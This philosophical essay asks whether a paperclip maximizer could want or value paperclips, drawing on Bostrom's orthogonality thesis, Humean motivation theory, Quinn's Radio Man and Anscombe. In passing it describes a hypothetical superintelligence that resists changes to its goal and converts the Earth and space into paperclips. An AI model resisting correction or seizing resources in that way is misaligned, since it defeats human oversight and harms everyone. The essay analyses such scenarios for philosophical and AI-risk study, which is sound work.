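# Whether a paperclip maximizer can be understood as valuing anything

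## The paperclip maximizer and the objection from intelligibility

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial agent, highly capable at planning and acting, whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, so the paperclip maximizer does not make paperclips to sell them or to please an owner. If it raises money or studies metallurgy, it does so only as a means to more paperclips.

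Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the paperclip maximizer to argue that a highly intelligent system need not have decent or even sensible aims. The example also raises a question in the philosophy of action, largely separate from risk, about whether anything could want or value paperclips in this way. According to a tradition that runs from Aristotle to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001), nobody can want a thing without seeing something good in it, and it is hard to say what would be good about a universe full of paperclips with no paper for them to hold.

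The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It seemed to him "perfectly possible" that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as it could, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper he added the story that most people remember, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, described a similar agent on a mailing list in March 2003, so the credit is not quite settled. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, follows the usual practice of crediting Bostrom.

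The example needs an "arbitrary" goal, one that nobody would think of defending, which also makes it awkward for a follower of Anscombe. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence included "general wisdom", which an Aristotelian would expect to involve knowing what is worth pursuing, but his later definition of intelligence has no such element.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom stated the general claim behind the example nine years later, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He asked readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He described these as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He called this the orthogonality thesis. With some exceptions, every point on the graph represents a logically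 possible agent, including one that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely.

Bostrom defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He preferred the word to "rationality" because some philosophers think being rational requires having sensible ends. He illustrated the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, since his argument required only that the man could plan superbly. John Danaher, in a blog post called *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), found this "a dubious definitional game" and suspected that anyone really skilled at planning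 could not stay indifferent to pain on Tuesdays.

That dispute concerns intelligence, while the puzzle about wanting paperclips concerns goals, which Bostrom defined much less fully. He remarked that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision processes. He did not say what else having a goal might require.

By "more or less", he allowed for a few exceptions, which he called weak constraints. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complex goal, because complex goals take up memory. The functional integration just mentioned may demand some processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently desires to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also read the qualification as allowing for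 paradoxical goals, not as an ethical limit. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, sets aside goals that contradict themselves (an even and odd number of apples on the same table) and goals that nobody could work out how to pursue. Making paperclips falls under none of these exceptions, because the goal is simple and consistent and an agent could work out how to start pursuing it.

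Bostrom also limited the thesis to which agents are logically possible, and added that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Later writers have divided the thesis further. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum post, separates logical orthogonality, on which a brilliant paperclip maximizer is one of the possible designs for a mind, from empirical orthogonality, which concerns how arbitrary goals would fare under realistic training and competition. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading, on which nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing need only be possible in some environment. The objection from intelligibility contradicts even the weakest of these claims, because it implies that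 nothing, whatever its design or environment, could have paperclips as its final goal.

### Steering, wanting and valuing

Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) gives the natural first reason to believe that a paperclip maximizer is possible: we seem able to imagine a machine with the goal of maximizing paperclips and an exceptional ability to use the world's resources to pursue it. But "having a goal" can mean at least three things, and it is not obvious which of them we are imagining.

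The least demanding sense of valuing is steering. A system steers toward an outcome if it reliably brings that outcome about across changing circumstances, working around obstacles. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "want" in roughly this sense. In the online *Resources for Chapter 3* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that an AI that "wants" something will behave as though it wants it and will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", whether or not it has anything like human desires or feelings. The system need not regard the outcome as good. On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximizer needs to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips would result from a given policy and which policy would result in a great many.

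To say that an agent wants paperclips is to credit it with an attitude, a desire that combines with its beliefs to explain what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes one test that philosophers of mind use, which is whether the system's dispositions as a whole are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Some theorists would say that an agent that steers flexibly enough toward paperclips passes this test, and that wanting requires nothing more. Others object to using the word "want" at all. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer science blog's response to Yudkowsky and Soares, questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

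Valuing something involves more than wanting it. A smoker who is trying to quit may badly want a cigarette without valuing smoking. On most accounts, valuing something also involves endorsing the desire for it, judging it worthwhile, or being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it.

Writers on AI move between these senses, often without saying so. Yudkowsky writes of an agent that makes paperclips because they are "what it wants". Tarsney explains final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sakes. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), does not commit to a definition, but roughly describes goals as the things that motivate a system's behaviour or the states it wants to achieve. Bostrom allows that the thesis might hold even for an "optimization process" so alien that it has no clear counterpart to beliefs and desires. Müller and Cannon quote an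 endnote from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which he makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. This looseness may be harmless when forecasting what a machine will do, but it matters a good deal when asking whether a goal of this kind is intelligible.

### The objection in four steps

The objection from intelligibility runs as follows.

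1. To have a final goal is to want or value what the goal describes.
2. To want or value something is to see something intelligibly good in it.
3. Nothing is intelligibly good about there being as many paperclips as possible.
4. So nothing could have that as its final goal.

Premise (1) is based on a literal reading of the ordinary language in the AI literature. If a final goal is what an agent wants or values for its own sake, then any limits on wanting and valuing are also limits on final goals.

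Premise (2) is the intelligibility requirement, and Anscombe is its best-known modern source. Something is "intelligibly good" if there is an answer to the question of what is good about it, and someone else could understand that answer without agreeing with it. Other attitudes seem to have similar conditions. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Philippa Foot* reports an example from Foot. It would make no sense to feel pride in laying one hand over the other three times in an hour, unless some special background, such as recovery from a stroke, made the movement an achievement. Without a suitable object, whatever the person feels is not pride. Premise (2) extends this idea to wanting and valuing, with goodness as the condition instead of achievement or advantage.

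Premise (3) is compatible with paperclips being useful. Anyone can understand wanting a box of them to hold papers together. But the maximizer's goal has no connection with that use. The maximizer would keep making paperclips even if there were no paper left.

There is a small gap between premises (2) and (3) as stated. People sometimes see good in things that have none, so an agent might want paperclips because it mistakenly thinks they are good. To close the gap, premise (3) has to mean that no one could intelligibly take anything about a maximal number of paperclips to be good. This stronger claim is harder to establish because it covers every possible agent and every possible mistake.

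Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat and plan ahead while they did it. Yudkowsky infers from this that there could be an agent that does the same without pay. A defender of the objection can grant everything about the planning but reply that the paid humans have an answer to the question "What for?", namely the wealth. The unpaid agent could make all the same calculations, but it would have no such answer, and if premise (2) is true, it would therefore not want to make paperclips.

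The objection from intelligibility differs from better-known arguments against orthogonality, such as what *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* calls the motivating-belief objection. According to that argument, a more intelligent agent has more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs, and accurate moral beliefs motivate, so intelligence tends to drive out bad goals. The objection from intelligibility doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is, and would rule out a dim paperclip maximizer as firmly as a brilliant one. It also doesn't concern morality. Revenge and domination are intelligible things to want, so a superintelligence bent on either would pass the test that the paperclip maximizer fails. Even if the objection works, then, it offers little reassurance about AI.

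Philosophers come to premises (2) and (3) from two quite different starting points, one of which is David Hume. According to the Humean theory of motivation, every action stems from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and belief alone does not motivate. According to the separate Humean theory of reasons, what an agent has reason to do depends on what that agent desires or values. Neither theory, as stated, limits what a desire can be for.

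The neo-Aristotelian view starts from forms of good that agents share, often what is good for a kind of living thing, such as health or company for human beings. On this view, these goods determine what counts as a reason, and a desire alone cannot create a reason where no such good is involved. Someone who holds this view will ask what good a heap of paperclips does, and for whom, before granting that an agent has any reason to build it.

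### Three possible verdicts

If the objection succeeds, no agent could have maximizing paperclips as its final goal, and "more or less any final goal" would have to exclude far more than a few paradoxical goals. It would presumably also exclude counting sand for its own sake, though it might still include calculating the decimals of pi, since people do find mathematics worth knowing.

Another possibility is that premise (2) or premise (3) is false. Perhaps an agent can want something without seeing any good in it, or perhaps an agent could intelligibly find something good in paperclips. In either case, the objection fails and gives no reason to deny that the maximizer wants paperclips in the full ordinary sense of the word.

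The remaining possibility is that premise (1) is false. An agent could then have a final goal, in the sense of steering toward an outcome for no further end, without wanting or valuing that outcome. The objection would limit only how we may describe the agent. Dung reaches a similar conclusion about the argument that a superintelligence with perfect moral knowledge would be motivated to behave well. That argument relies on strong moral internalism, which, in the version he examines, holds that nobody can sincerely judge that she morally ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A machine could still announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalists would merely deny that it had sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

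The parallel is imperfect. We can deny that Dung's machine makes a moral judgment and still explain what it does by its goal. But if we deny that a paperclip maximizer wants paperclips, we need another explanation for why it keeps making them.

The discussion begins with premise (2). Many defenders of the Humean theory of motivation believe that wanting is only a disposition to act. If so, the premise is false of wanting, whereas Anscombe's requirement that a want be intelligible supports it. Premise (3) comes next, and what neo-Aristotelians and Humeans count as a reason bears on it. Premise (1) depends on how an interpreter assigns goals to an agent, and on whether assigning them already credits the agent with wants. An account of what valuing requires beyond wanting bears on both (1) and (2). The more valuing requires, the more plausible (2) becomes and the less plausible it is that every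 final goal involves valuing. The final question is whether an agent we cannot understand as valuing could still exist, which leads back to premise (1) and what follows if it is false.

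## Wanting as a disposition in the Humean theory of motivation

According to premise (2) of the objection, to want something is to see something intelligibly good in it. Humeans about motivation reject this because they usually understand wanting something as a disposition to bring it about, and an agent can be disposed to make paperclips whether or not it sees any good in them. This account explains a paperclip maximizer's behavior very well. Philosophers still dispute whether it explains what wanting is, and the best-known reason for doubt is Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios for no purpose.

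### Hume on reason and the passions

The theory is named after David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740, Book 2, Part 3, Section 3) that reason cannot oppose a passion, because reason alone never moves anyone to act. By "passions" he meant desires, aversions and emotions generally, and he was rejecting the old picture of a virtuous person as someone whose reason defeats her passions. Arithmetic guides action only when someone has a use for the answer, as a merchant does when he adds up what he owes. Knowledge of causes tells us how to get or avoid things, but it would leave us unmoved if we cared about neither the cause nor the effect. Hume concluded that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions".

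Hume also argued that only something that can be false can be contrary to reason, and that passions cannot be false. An idea is true or false according to whether it agrees with what it represents, but a passion is an "original existence" and represents nothing. People who call a passion unreasonable are actually criticizing a judgment that accompanies it. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of someone who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he irrationally believes in vampires. Without such a mistake, Hume thought, a man who would rather let the whole world be destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason, and neither does one who chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort.

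Hume thought that a preference, like a person's height, can neither agree nor conflict with reason. He did not say that someone with the first preference would have a reason to let the world end, or that these preferences would be good or sane. He thought that we condemn people through our sentiments, and nothing in the passage stops us from being appalled.

Hume's example of the scratched finger also involves a desire that everyone understands. The preference is monstrous only because it puts avoiding a scratch above saving the world. Wanting to spare a stranger some discomfort, as in his other example, is just as easy to understand. A follower of Anscombe could therefore accept both examples and still insist that nobody could want paperclips for their own sake. Later in the *Treatise* (2.3.9), Hume allowed that some passions come from a natural impulse that is "perfectly unaccountable",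 but his examples were such familiar human desires as hunger, lust, and the desire that our friends be happy and our enemies suffer. Extending his view to the paperclip maximizer requires the further claim that a desire can have any object.

Modern Humeans make that claim, but to do so they have to reject Hume's view that a passion represents nothing. If that view were right, it is hard to see what would make the maximizer's passion one for paperclips rather than staples. Modern Humeans therefore say that a desire has a content, a way the world might be, and differs from a belief in how it relates to that content. How close Hume came to the modern theory is a matter of interpretation. Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, offers a new reading of Hume's account before relating it to current disputes.

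### Smith's formulation and direction of fit

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the theory its standard modern form. He used the term "motivating reason" for the psychological state that explains an action by showing what the agent was trying to achieve. His central principle specifies what such a state consists of:

A state R is an agent's motivating reason to φ at a given time if and only if there is some ψ such that R consists of the agent's desire to ψ and her belief that she would ψ if she were to φ.

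Here φ and ψ stand for things the agent might do. Suppose the maximizer wants to increase the number of paperclips (ψ) and believes that it would do so if it ordered a tonne of wire (φ). Together, that desire and belief are its motivating reason for ordering the wire. Smith later added that the desire and the belief must be appropriately related, because an agent can have both without connecting them.

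Smith's argument that every motivating reason must include a desire depends on what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, so a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, and the believer should change it. Desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so when the world doesn't match a desire, the desire is merely unsatisfied, and the agent tries to change the world. Björn Petersson compares beliefs to a map and says desires set the destination.

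Smith replaced normative talk of what "should" change with a claim about dispositions. A belief that p tends to disappear when the subject perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to survive and disposes the subject to make p true. For example, if the maximizer believes its storage bin is full and wants it to be, then looks inside and finds it empty, it loses the belief but keeps the desire and begins filling the bin.

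Smith argued from this that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. Such a person has a goal, to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and to be in such a state is to desire something.

If this argument is sound, it supports premise (1) of the objection from intelligibility, at least for wanting, because whatever has a goal thereby has a desire. But it also undermines premise (2), because a state can persist despite contrary evidence and lead an agent to change the world even if the agent sees nothing good in the result.

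The definition does not require any feeling, either. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, report Smith's argument against treating desires as sensations. Smith argues that a desire, unlike a sensation, can persist while the person feels nothing. For example, a father still wants his daughter to pass her exams while he is absorbed in a crossword. Smithies and Weiss also quote Robert Stalnaker's dispositional definition, on which a desire that p is a disposition to do whatever would tend to make p true if one's beliefs were correct. This definition places no limit on what p may be.

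Some Humeans, such as Neil Sinhababu (2009), defend a stronger theory than Smith's, on which reasoning can change an agent's desires only if one of its premises is a desire. Sinhababu thinks that otherwise reason looks like "passion's master rather than its slave". On this version, no argument could lead a maximizer to give up paperclips unless it started from something the maximizer already wanted, and the maximizer wants only paperclips for their own sake. Smith's principle covers only what explains an action once an agent has its desires, so it would hold even if pure reflection could change them.

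The theory might seem to be true only by definition. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use "desire" in a fairly technical sense, to mean simply a motivational mental state. In that sense, every action trivially involves a desire, and the maximizer trivially has one. Anscombe's followers can accept this and say that they were talking about wanting in the ordinary sense. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith in the same journal, Philip Pettit objected instead that Smith had missed the central issue between Humeans and their opponents, and that his arguments would not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

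One can also accept direction of fit and reject the dispositional account. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* argues that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do, and that this view is consistent with the difference in direction of fit. If this view is correct, steering toward paperclips is not enough for wanting them. The maximizer would also have to believe that there is a reason to make them. That belief might be false, so the view does not obviously make the maximizer impossible, but it brings wanting closer to what premise (2) requires.

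Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, argues more directly against requirements of this kind. Some of his opponents hold that a consideration can move an agent only if it at least seems to the agent to justify the action. Smith says this is "clearly false" because especially perverse agents may act on a consideration that they know counts against what they are doing. For example, a man might smash a vase precisely because smashing it would be pointless and cruel. Smith's opponents can reply that the man sees something attractive in defiance. That reply defends premise (2) in the man's case, but it helps little with a maximizer, because a maximizer has nothing to defy.

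### Explaining an action and justifying it

Smith's theory concerns what explains action, while the Humean theory of reasons concerns what counts in favour of it. People often confuse the two because both give desire a central place. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the difference with a case in which you are standing on someone's foot, and you stay there because you want to hurt him and believe that this hurts. That desire and belief are your motivating reason, but you still have a normative reason to get off his foot. The Humean theory of motivation covers only motivating reasons.

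Smith accepts the Humean theory of motivation but rejects the Humean theory of reasons. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that normative reasons depend on what everyone would desire for its own sake if their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Everyone would have to converge on the same desires, so a desire that others would not come to share would give nobody a normative reason. He now thinks his account of why desires are open to criticism was wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency, but he still believes that moral requirements apply to all reflective agents.

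Someone with views like Smith's can therefore say that a paperclip maximizer wants paperclips, that this desire fully explains what it does, and that it has no good reason to do any of it. For premise (2), only the theory of motivation matters, since the premise limits what an agent can want and not what it ought to do. (Bostrom claimed that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on the Humean theory of motivation, so Humeans may be defending more than he needed.)

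### A choice between 1,000 and 1,200 paperclips

Suppose a maximizer can run one of two machines. The first is certain to make 1,000 paperclips. The second has a 60% chance of making 2,000 and a 40% chance of jamming and making none.

To explain its choice, a Humean needs to know what the maximizer believes about the machines and how strongly it desires each outcome. Assume that its beliefs match the odds just given. Assume also that it cares equally about each additional paperclip, so that it desires 2,000 paperclips exactly twice as strongly as 1,000. According to the theories of instrumental rationality that Smith has in mind, the strength of an agent's desire for a means should be proportional to how strongly it desires the end and how confident it is that the means will achieve it. With the number of paperclips as the unit of strength, the figures are:

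- First machine: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000
- Second machine: (0.6 × 2,000) + (0.4 × 0) = 1,200

The maximizer runs the second machine. If the machine jams, we can still explain the choice in the same way, because the explanation depends on what the maximizer believed beforehand.

We can use the same method to work out what would have changed its choice. If it had thought that the second machine had only a 45% chance of working, the second figure would have been 900, and it would have run the first machine. It might also have chosen the first machine if it cared a little less about each paperclip than about the one before. For example, if the strength of its desire grew with the square root of the number of paperclips, the figures at the original probability would be about 31.6 for the first machine and 26.8 for the second. A goal of "as many paperclips as possible" does not determine how the maximizer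 treats risk, so an explanation of its choice must include how strongly it desires each outcome as well as what it desires.

Humeans can also say when a maximizer has chosen badly. Hubin describes a gambler who cares only about maximizing his winnings and knows that the events he is betting on are independent, but bets in a way that would make sense only if they were dependent. His bets are irrational even though none of his beliefs is. If a maximizer with the original beliefs and desires ran the first machine, it would make the same sort of mistake. A Humean could criticize how it pursued paperclips but would have no objection to the pursuit itself.

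Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard think even this explanation leaves a gap. They argue that a desire for an end cannot by itself explain why anyone is moved to take the means, and that the agent must also respond to a norm of practical reason that does not depend on its desires. Stephen Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, replies that the desire is enough, because to desire an end is already to have some motivation to bring it about. If Nagel and Korsgaard are right, the maximizer needs to follow a norm about taking means, which seems to have nothing to do with whether paperclips are good. But Korsgaard also argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that nobody can be required to take the means to an end unless there is something normative about the end as well. If she is right about that too, filling the gap requires something close to premise (2).

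If Finlay is right, we can explain the choice of machine without asking "Why paperclips?" Someone who asks this might want to know what further end the paperclips serve, but they serve none. Or she might want to know how the maximizer came to have this goal. Perhaps a programmer made a mistake, but that is a fact about the maximizer's history, which the maximizer need not know. If she wants to know what is good about paperclips, the Humean has no answer and doesn't need one to explain the choice. We could replace "paperclips" with "staples" throughout the calculation and explain equally well what a staple maximizer does.

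An opponent can concede all of this and still point out that the explanation would work just as well if we replaced "desire" with a made-up word for whatever internal state drives the machine. The calculation shows that such a state could guide a great deal of intelligent behaviour, but not that having it amounts to wanting anything.

### Quinn's Radio Man

Quinn raised a similar doubt in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), an essay that Smithies and Weiss quote at length. He imagined being in a "strange functional state" that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't turn them on to hear anything or for any other purpose, and the state consists only of this disposition. Philosophers call the character Radio Man. Quinn granted that the state might help explain causally why he turns on a particular radio. But he thought it "does not make the act sensible" and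 gives him no reason to turn on radios, even when he would lose nothing by it.

Smithies and Weiss point out that what Radio Man does depends on his beliefs and his other desires, so we cannot dismiss his behaviour as a reflex. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he also believes that someone has wired them to explosives. His state therefore combines with belief in the way that Smith's principle requires.

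Quinn was arguing about reasons, and he said he was not at all sure whether Radio Man's state counts as a desire. His example counts against the dispositional account of wanting only if we also assume that anyone who wants something for its own sake has at least some reason to pursue it. If that is true, and Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios, then he doesn't want to turn them on. A disposition to bring something about would not be enough for wanting it, and the Humean's quick rejection of premise (2) would fail.

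### Whether Radio Man wants anything

A Humean about reasons can insist that Radio Man does have a reason. Drai defends the claim that desires are normatively significant against Quinn, Jonathan Dancy and Derek Parfit. The claim that Radio Man has a reason sounds less strange if the reason can be very weak, since people who say someone has "no reason" to do something often mean he has no reason worth acting on. Smithies and Weiss themselves use this point when they discuss Donald Davidson's man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They say he has a reason to drink it, but a much stronger reason not to if he knows it will make him sick.

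On this view, almost anything else Radio Man cares about would outweigh his reason. Nothing would outweigh the maximizer's reason, because the maximizer cares about nothing else. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to accept that the maximizer would have most reason to turn the Earth into paperclips. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because the maximizer's reason would give the rest of us no reason to help.

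One can also agree with Quinn that Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios, but say that he still wants to. This reply keeps Smith's dispositional account and gives up the assumption that a desire for something always provides a reason to pursue it. It suits people who accept the Humean theory of motivation but not the Humean theory of reasons. They can say that the maximizer wants paperclips but has no reason to make them, so premise (2) is still false.

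Defenders of the dispositional account then have to explain why an ordinary desire such as thirst seems to count in favour of acting on it when Radio Man's desire does not. Smith's *Scanlon on Desire and the Explanation of Action* (2011), which defends the account against T. M. Scanlon, suggests that Radio Man lacks a kind of liking. He is disposed to make the world a certain way but would get no pleasure from the result. Smith now describes both affective and motivational dispositions as "constitutive of intrinsic desire". An unfeeling maximizer would have only the motivational ones. By Smith's 1987 argument, it has a desire because it has a goal, but on his more recent description it might have only part of a desire.

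Smithies and Weiss go further and deny that Radio Man has any desire to turn on radios. They begin with what they call the reflective access constraint, on which you have a reason to do something (one that makes it rational given your limited information) only if it would be rational for you to believe on reflection that you have that reason. Suppose Radio Man asks himself why he keeps turning on radios. He doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy turning them on, and it benefits nobody. He can discover his disposition only by observing what he does, and merely having the disposition doesn't count in favour of acting on it. He should conclude that he has no reason to turn on radios, and by this constraint he would be right.

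They think he lacks any feeling of attraction to turning on radios. When someone feels attracted to something, the feeling presents it in a positive light, and she can know this by introspection. They argue that every basic desire, meaning one that does not depend on any further reason, gives a person a reason for action without support from other reasons, and that only feelings of attraction and aversion, or dispositions to have them, can give reasons in this way. So every basic desire is either such a feeling or a disposition to have one.

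The account sharply separates desire from behaviour. Smithies and Weiss discuss a madman, adapted from an example by David Lewis, who feels averse to pain but whose feelings drive him to pursue it. They say he wants to avoid pain. By the same reasoning, a machine that spent its existence making paperclips but felt drawn only to staples would want staples.

Whether a maximizer wants paperclips therefore depends on whether it feels anything about them. If it has no feelings, it is what Smithies and Weiss call an affective zombie, and it wants nothing. They can still explain what it does, because they recognize a broader category of motivational states that combine with representations to produce behaviour in both conscious and unconscious creatures. This is consistent with premise (1) being false, in which case the maximizer has its final goal and pursues it without wanting paperclips.

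If the maximizer felt drawn to paperclips for their own sake, Smithies and Weiss would have to say that it wants them and has a reason to make them. In their view, feeling attracted to turning on radios would give someone a reason to do it even if it had no value and he did not believe it had any. Such a feeling is much less than the intelligibility requirement demands. It would present paperclips to the maximizer as good in some thin sense, but the maximizer would not need to be able to say what was good about them.

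The weakest part of Smithies and Weiss's argument is the claim that every basic desire provides a reason, which anyone who gives the second reply will reject. They defend it by saying that our everyday conception of desire includes giving reasons as well as causing action, and that a state that gives no reasons does not deserve the name. But they list three roles that we associate with desire, which are motivating, giving reasons and causing feelings, and Radio Man's state only motivates. How many of these roles a state must have to count as a desire seems to depend partly on how we decide to use the word.

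A maximizer might also do better than Radio Man on the reflective access constraint. Its designers could give it direct access to its own goal, so it would not have to learn what it was disposed to do by watching itself make paperclips. That would remove one of Smithies and Weiss's two grounds for disqualifying Radio Man's state. The other would remain, because an agent can know that it is disposed to make paperclips without knowing of anything that counts in favour of making them.

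### A goal that organizes everything

The maximizer's goal organizes everything it does, from raising money to repairing its own hardware, while Radio Man's disposition is a quirk in an otherwise ordinary life. Someone who thinks the maximizer wants things may hope that this difference makes it a better candidate than Radio Man.

The maximizer's behavior is more organized than Radio Man's, which makes it easier to say that the maximizer wants something. A tendency that operates only when a radio is nearby might be an elaborate tic, but it is hard to describe decades of coordinated planning without mentioning what the planner is after. Organization also removes one source of Radio Man's strangeness. When he asks why he is wasting his time, the question has force because he has other uses for that time. The maximizer has no other final goal, so making paperclips can't distract it from one.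 If Radio Man troubles us because his disposition seems alien to him, like a compulsion, the maximizer need not trouble us in the same way.

Neither point explains what is good about paperclips. Suppose Radio Man's disposition grows until he is buying factories to make more radios to turn on, investing in power stations to keep them on, and studying electrical engineering so he can run the power stations. He can now explain what nearly everything he does is for, but he can say no more than before about why the radios should be on.

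We can also start with a simple machine that bends any wire it finds into a paperclip, and gradually make it better at planning. It never acquires an answer to the question of what makes paperclips worth wanting. Better planning makes the agent more complex and may give us better grounds for calling its state a desire, but the object of that desire remains as unintelligible as before.

A Humean might object that a thing can become worth caring about because people build their lives around it. Stamp collecting is a weak example, because stamps are beautiful and rare, and collecting them brings knowledge and company, so anyone could have understood the interest before the collector had built a life around it. A better example would be an end with no such appeal, but people are likely to disagree about that just as they do about paperclips. Sharon Street, for example, would say that an eccentric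 whose strange values all cohere need not be mistaken.

### Whether a basic desire can be irrational

Even if the maximizer's desire is unintelligible to us, there may be nothing wrong with it. Hubin says that a basic desire, meaning one that no other desire motivates, cannot be irrational in a way that stops it from giving the agent a reason, provided that it is logically possible to satisfy the desire. A desire for paperclips meets that condition.

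Hubin thinks Hume's own argument fails. Hume assumed that judging whether something is rational means judging whether it is likely to be true. Parfit objected that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, and Hubin supports him with the example of a gambler who bets irrationally without holding any irrational belief. But Hubin thinks a "Neo-Humean" can accept this and keep Hume's conclusion. We can criticize a basic desire for its effects, as when a desire to watch the late show every night interferes with things the viewer cares about more. The desire is then a nuisance, but it still carries some weight in favour of watching the show. The maximizer has no other basic desires, so its desire for paperclips cannot be a nuisance in this way.

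In a note, Hubin allows that passing desires may give no reasons when nothing the person really values supports them, and says that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better term for the state he has in mind. He could then agree with Quinn about Radio Man and still hold that the maximizer has a reason to make paperclips, as long as it values them.

Hubin then considers several ways in which a basic desire might be irrational in itself. Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive repeated and vivid awareness of the relevant facts. Hubin answers that someone might lose his desire for tripe if he thought hard about where tripe comes from, but that would show only that he is squeamish. To show that the desire was irrational, Brandt would need to show that it should disappear. Similarly, a fault in its circuits might make a maximizer lose interest in paperclips after contemplating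 the chemistry of steel, and this would not show that its interest had been irrational.

Parfit argued that some patterns of concern are irrational because they are arbitrary, such as a man's indifference to pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Hubin replies that things are arbitrary only from some point of view. The fact that a pain is mine rather than yours may be arbitrary from a moral point of view, but not from a prudential one. A critic who calls caring about paperclips arbitrary therefore has to show that reason requires everyone to adopt the point of view from which it is arbitrary. Hubin argues that critics of the Neo-Humean view need to supply a theory that shows this and that the theories he examines fail, though he does not claim to have proved that no theory could succeed.

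Hubin's reply to Richard Norman bears most directly on the objection from intelligibility. Norman, borrowing an example from Anscombe, argued that wanting just a saucer of mud is unintelligible and cannot be an ultimate reason for acting. Hubin imagines a woman called Scarlet who wants a particular saucer of mud to be always in her possession. He suggests that we are puzzled partly because we don't yet know what would satisfy her. She might want to own the mud, or to hold it because she believes it protects her from poltergeists. Once we know exactly what she wants, we may still wonder how she came to want it, but a desire can be intelligible even if nobody knows its cause.

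Hubin agrees that if Scarlet wants the mud for no further reason, we lack what he calls sympathetic understanding. We would have it if she told us that the mud came from her old home and reminded her of her land. But he thinks it is Scarlet, more than her desire, that we fail to understand, and that she has a reason to keep the mud whether or not anyone sympathizes. Norman might instead mean that nobody can give a further reason for wanting mud. Hubin replies that the same is true of every basic desire, including the desire to avoid pain. Facts about the bodies and minds of nearly all human beings can explain that desire, but they don't justify it.

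This is a good answer to someone who says that Scarlet's desire gives her no reason. Premise (2) makes the stronger claim that she has no such desire. Hubin's reply begins by supposing that she wants the mud for no further reason, which a defender of premise (2) would not grant. He is entitled to suppose this if wanting is a disposition to act, but if wanting is something more, he may have described only a woman who never lets go of a saucer of mud, not one who wants it.

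## Anscombe's requirement that a want be intelligible

Scarlet's saucer of mud comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a book about what it is to act on purpose. Anscombe thought that someone who sees nothing good about having the mud does not want it, even if he says he does and holds on to it tightly.

Anscombe's discussion is the main support for premise (2), but it counts against the paperclip maximizer only if it rules out paperclips as something that can be intelligibly wanted. Her successors disagree about how much it rules out.

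### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from two others. "Why?" can ask for evidence (the cafeteria is serving french fries, because the sign said so) or for a cause (the lights went out because a fuse blew). Anscombe meant the sense that asks for a person's reason, as when a man walks out of a lecture because he needs more coffee. She did not want to define it as a request for a reason for acting, because that phrase needs explaining about as much as "intentional" does. Instead, she looked at the answers people give and the ways they reject the question. Someone can reject it by saying she didn't know she was doing the thing, or that it was involuntary, like the jerk of a leg when a doctor taps the knee.

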